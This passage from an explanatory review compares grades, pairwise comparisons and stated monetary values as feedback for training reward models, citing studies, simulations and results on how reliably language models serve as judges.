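
Wang and colleagues found much less conflict when the same annotators graded two responses and then compared them. The difference in helpfulness grades correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the preference. But these annotators had just graded both responses, which probably encouraged them to make their comparisons match their grades. A better test would have the same people grade responses separately and compare them days later.

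Comparisons also revealed differences that the grades missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness grade, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This matters most at the top of the scale. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of responses received more than the middle grade of 4, and people often gave the maximum of 7. A developer could reserve the top grade for exceptional responses, but would probably have to revise the guidelines as models improved.

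### Which format trains the better reward model

A format that people find easier doesn't necessarily train a better reward model. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one small neural network on grades and another on comparisons, then tested both on 1,314 new translations. The correlation between predicted rewards and a standard measure of translation quality was 0.22 with grades and 0.13 with comparisons. Training a translation system on these rewards raised its score from 27.0 to 28.1 with grades and to 27.8 with comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 100.

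Grades did better in this study even though annotators agreed on them no more than they did on comparisons. However, the human dataset was tiny, and the researchers supplemented it with 90,000 automatically scored translations. In earlier work, 148,000 star ratings from users of a shopping site had been too unreliable to learn from directly, so careful collection can matter more than quantity.

Bansal and colleagues found that the result also depends on how the developer tests the trained model. They collected grades and comparisons from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo and trained a reward model on each. For every test prompt, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked one. People then judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people compared responses, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage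 points, and the one trained on grades raised it by 5.3. When people graded responses, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. So evaluating models only with comparisons may give an advantage to training on comparisons.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* avoids some of these problems because both formats cover the same prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to identify the better of two responses:

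| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness grades, with squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by the strength of the preference | 92.7 |
| Grades first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Grades did better overall than plain comparisons, even though the test consists of comparisons. Most of this advantage disappears when the comparisons record strength, and the remaining difference of 0.3 points is too small to mean much. The results also varied by type of task. Plain comparisons did better on mathematics and code, 97.9 to 95.8, and grades did better on difficult conversations, 84.2 to 80.3. The team also tried converting grades into comparisons for Bradley-Terry training, but early results were worse than with comparisons people had made directly.

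This is good evidence that grades can train a competitive reward model. But annotators saw both responses when they graded, so the result may not apply to projects that show responses one at a time.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that comparisons can't settle trade-offs between prompts, also built a dataset of more than 25,000 pairs of responses to test their alternative. They asked some annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, and asked others to value the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They reported that adding the extra question to a comparison made it take roughly 6 to 10% longer.

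In the main experiment, two hypothetical models differed on only three prompts. An annotator compared the responses to each prompt, said how much each improvement was worth, and chose which model they preferred overall. The researchers then trained on either the comparisons alone or the stated amounts, and checked which model each method favored. In 401 trials, training on amounts favored the annotator's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on comparisons.

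The two methods rarely disagreed, doing so in only 48 trials. When an annotator liked the two models equally, both methods counted as correct. The published percentages imply that this happened in 12 of the 48. In the other 36, the amounts led to the preferred model 32 times and the comparisons four times.

But this experiment tests only whether a person's stated amounts predict their own overall choice. Before averaging across annotators, a developer needs to know whether one person's $5 means the same as another's, which the experiment doesn't test. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results, which may have made the advantage look larger than it is.

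Only five people labeled the dataset, and each training pair has a label from just one of them. On a small separate set, they agreed about 67% of the time. They stated what they would pay for a better response, but nobody paid. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real and stated payments usually don't differ greatly in economic experiments. Still, people may find it harder to price a better answer to a stranger's question than a familiar product.

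When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset, using amounts hardly changed how often it favored the right response in new pairs. What changed was which pairs it got right:

| Share of pairs in which the model favored the right response | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
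| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differed mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

This fits the theory, since training on amounts should focus on important improvements at the expense of minor ones. But both models were close to chance overall. The experiments also didn't include grades from 1 to 5, so they don't show whether asking about money works better than asking for grades.

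### When it helps to mix formats

A developer with a limited budget can collect both grades and comparisons. Fageot and colleagues tested this mix with SCoRa, their model that learns from both, on simulated noisy judgments of 100 items with hidden qualities. When both formats cost the same and the items to judge were chosen at random, mixing had no advantage, and comparisons alone did slightly better.

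Combining grades and comparisons worked best when the simulation rewarded accuracy about the best items and a few items were far better than the rest. The simulated developer first collected cheap grades, which quickly identified the weak items, then spent the rest of the budget mostly on comparisons to separate the items with high estimated quality. In one setting, the correlation with the true qualities, weighted toward the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. Spending at least 10% of the budget on each format gave almost the full benefit.

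That setting assumed a very large budget, equivalent to 1,000 grades per item. Each grade was only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a comparison used as much of the budget as eight grades. At smaller budgets, mixing still worked best, but the gains were smaller.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study smaller budgets and let an algorithm choose each judgment. The goal is to find the best k items in a pool. After every judgment, the algorithm updates its estimate of each item's quality, θ, and sets a cutoff, q, that about k items should exceed. In its simplest form, the algorithm tries to reduce

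$$\sum_{\text{selected}} E[\max(q-\theta,0)]+\sum_{\text{rejected}} E[\max(\theta-q,0)]$$

The first sum is how far the selected items are expected to fall below the cutoff, and the second is how far the rejected items are expected to rise above it. Suppose the cutoff is 3.5 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5. A selected item with an estimated quality of 3.6 adds about 0.15 to the sum, while an item at 4.6 adds only about 0.002. The algorithm chooses the judgment that reduces the sum most for its cost, so it concentrates on items near the cutoff. Near the end, it switches to judgments that could immediately improve the selection.

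In the simulations, thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, with a budget equivalent to four grades per item. The mixed method used most of the first half of the budget on grades and then gradually moved to comparisons. Grades alone produced losses 1.3 to 16 times as large as those of the mixed method. When each comparison counted as two grades against the budget, comparisons alone did about as well as the mixed method. When each counted as three, the loss rose by 57 to 167% for comparisons alone and by 43 to 88% for the mixed method.

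The value of mixing therefore depends on the actual cost of a comparison. Both simulations assume that a comparison costs more than a grade, but people in the experiments by Shah and colleagues finished the comparison tasks faster. When responses are long, reading may take most of the time, so an annotator who has already read two responses to grade them would need little extra time to compare them. The number of responses also matters, because five responses need five grades but have ten possible pairs. At the prices Bansal and colleagues paid for GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments, grading five responses would cost about 3 cents and comparing every pair about 13 cents, partly because they ran each comparison in both orders.

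These results are most useful for a developer who wants to pick a few excellent responses. A reward model also has to recognize poor and dangerous ones, so spending most of the budget on the best responses could leave it with too little data on the rest.

### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human annotators with language models, which may be unreliable in different ways. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. They recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then rewrote the other response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering while keeping its factual content. This reversed the preference about 35% of the time when the judge compared the responses, but only 9% when it graded each one from 1 to 7.

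Grades might seem stable only because they are too coarse to register small changes. When two responses followed formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same grade in 85 to 93% of cases. When the judges compared the responses instead, they called only 2 to 7% of the comparisons a tie, although ties were allowed.

Another test makes coarseness a less likely explanation. In each pair, one response followed three formatting instructions and the other broke at least one. When Tripathi and colleagues made the worse response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions. The accuracy of grades hardly changed. So separate grades were more reliable for instructions that a program can check. On open-ended questions, not every reversal is a mistake, because a change in tone may improve a response.

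Even a single judge's comparisons can violate transitivity and independence of other options, before the developer combines any votes. Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama 3 models preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in about 8 to 11% of cases. When the models ranked three responses, replacing the third reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17% of cases.

The number of ties also depends on how the developer handles the order of the responses. Bansal and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie if GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its answer when they swapped the order of the responses, and 47% of its comparisons were ties. Tripathi and colleagues instead combined the judge's probabilities from both orders.

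The models in both studies are now old, so these rates may not apply to current judges. Still, people made fewer errors when comparing in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, while these language models were easier to mislead when comparing. The best format for people may therefore not be the best for a model, so a developer should test the judge that will provide the feedback.

### Telling noise from real disagreement

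The simulations by Fageot and colleagues and by Goldberger and Rudi give each item a single true quality, so they can't show which format is fairer when people want different things, as the parents and science teachers do in the blue sky example.

Filtering can remove the cases in which fairness matters. In an example from Wang and colleagues, four annotators judge a pair of responses −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favor the first response. The three closest judgments, −1, 2 and 3, are too far apart, so the team drops the pair. This removes noise if the annotators misread the responses, but if they want different things, it removes evidence of a real conflict and makes the data look more reliable.

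Asking the same people again can help separate noise from disagreement. Suppose 15 of 25 annotators prefer response A and ten prefer B. If they all have the same 60% chance of choosing A each time, the chance that an annotator repeats their first choice is

$$0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$$

About 13 of the 25 would then repeat their answer. If 15 people firmly prefer A and ten firmly prefer B, all 25 would.

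In the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, students who compared translations were much more consistent with themselves (0.51) than with each other (0.24). This suggests that some of the differences between students were stable, although remembering an earlier answer could also make people more consistent. The gap was smaller for grades (0.40 against 0.23), and putting everyone's grades on the same scale narrowed it further. So some of the graders' disagreement came from how they used the scale, but the rest could reflect different standards or different skill at judging translations. Asking annotators to explain a few repeated judgments would help distinguish the two.
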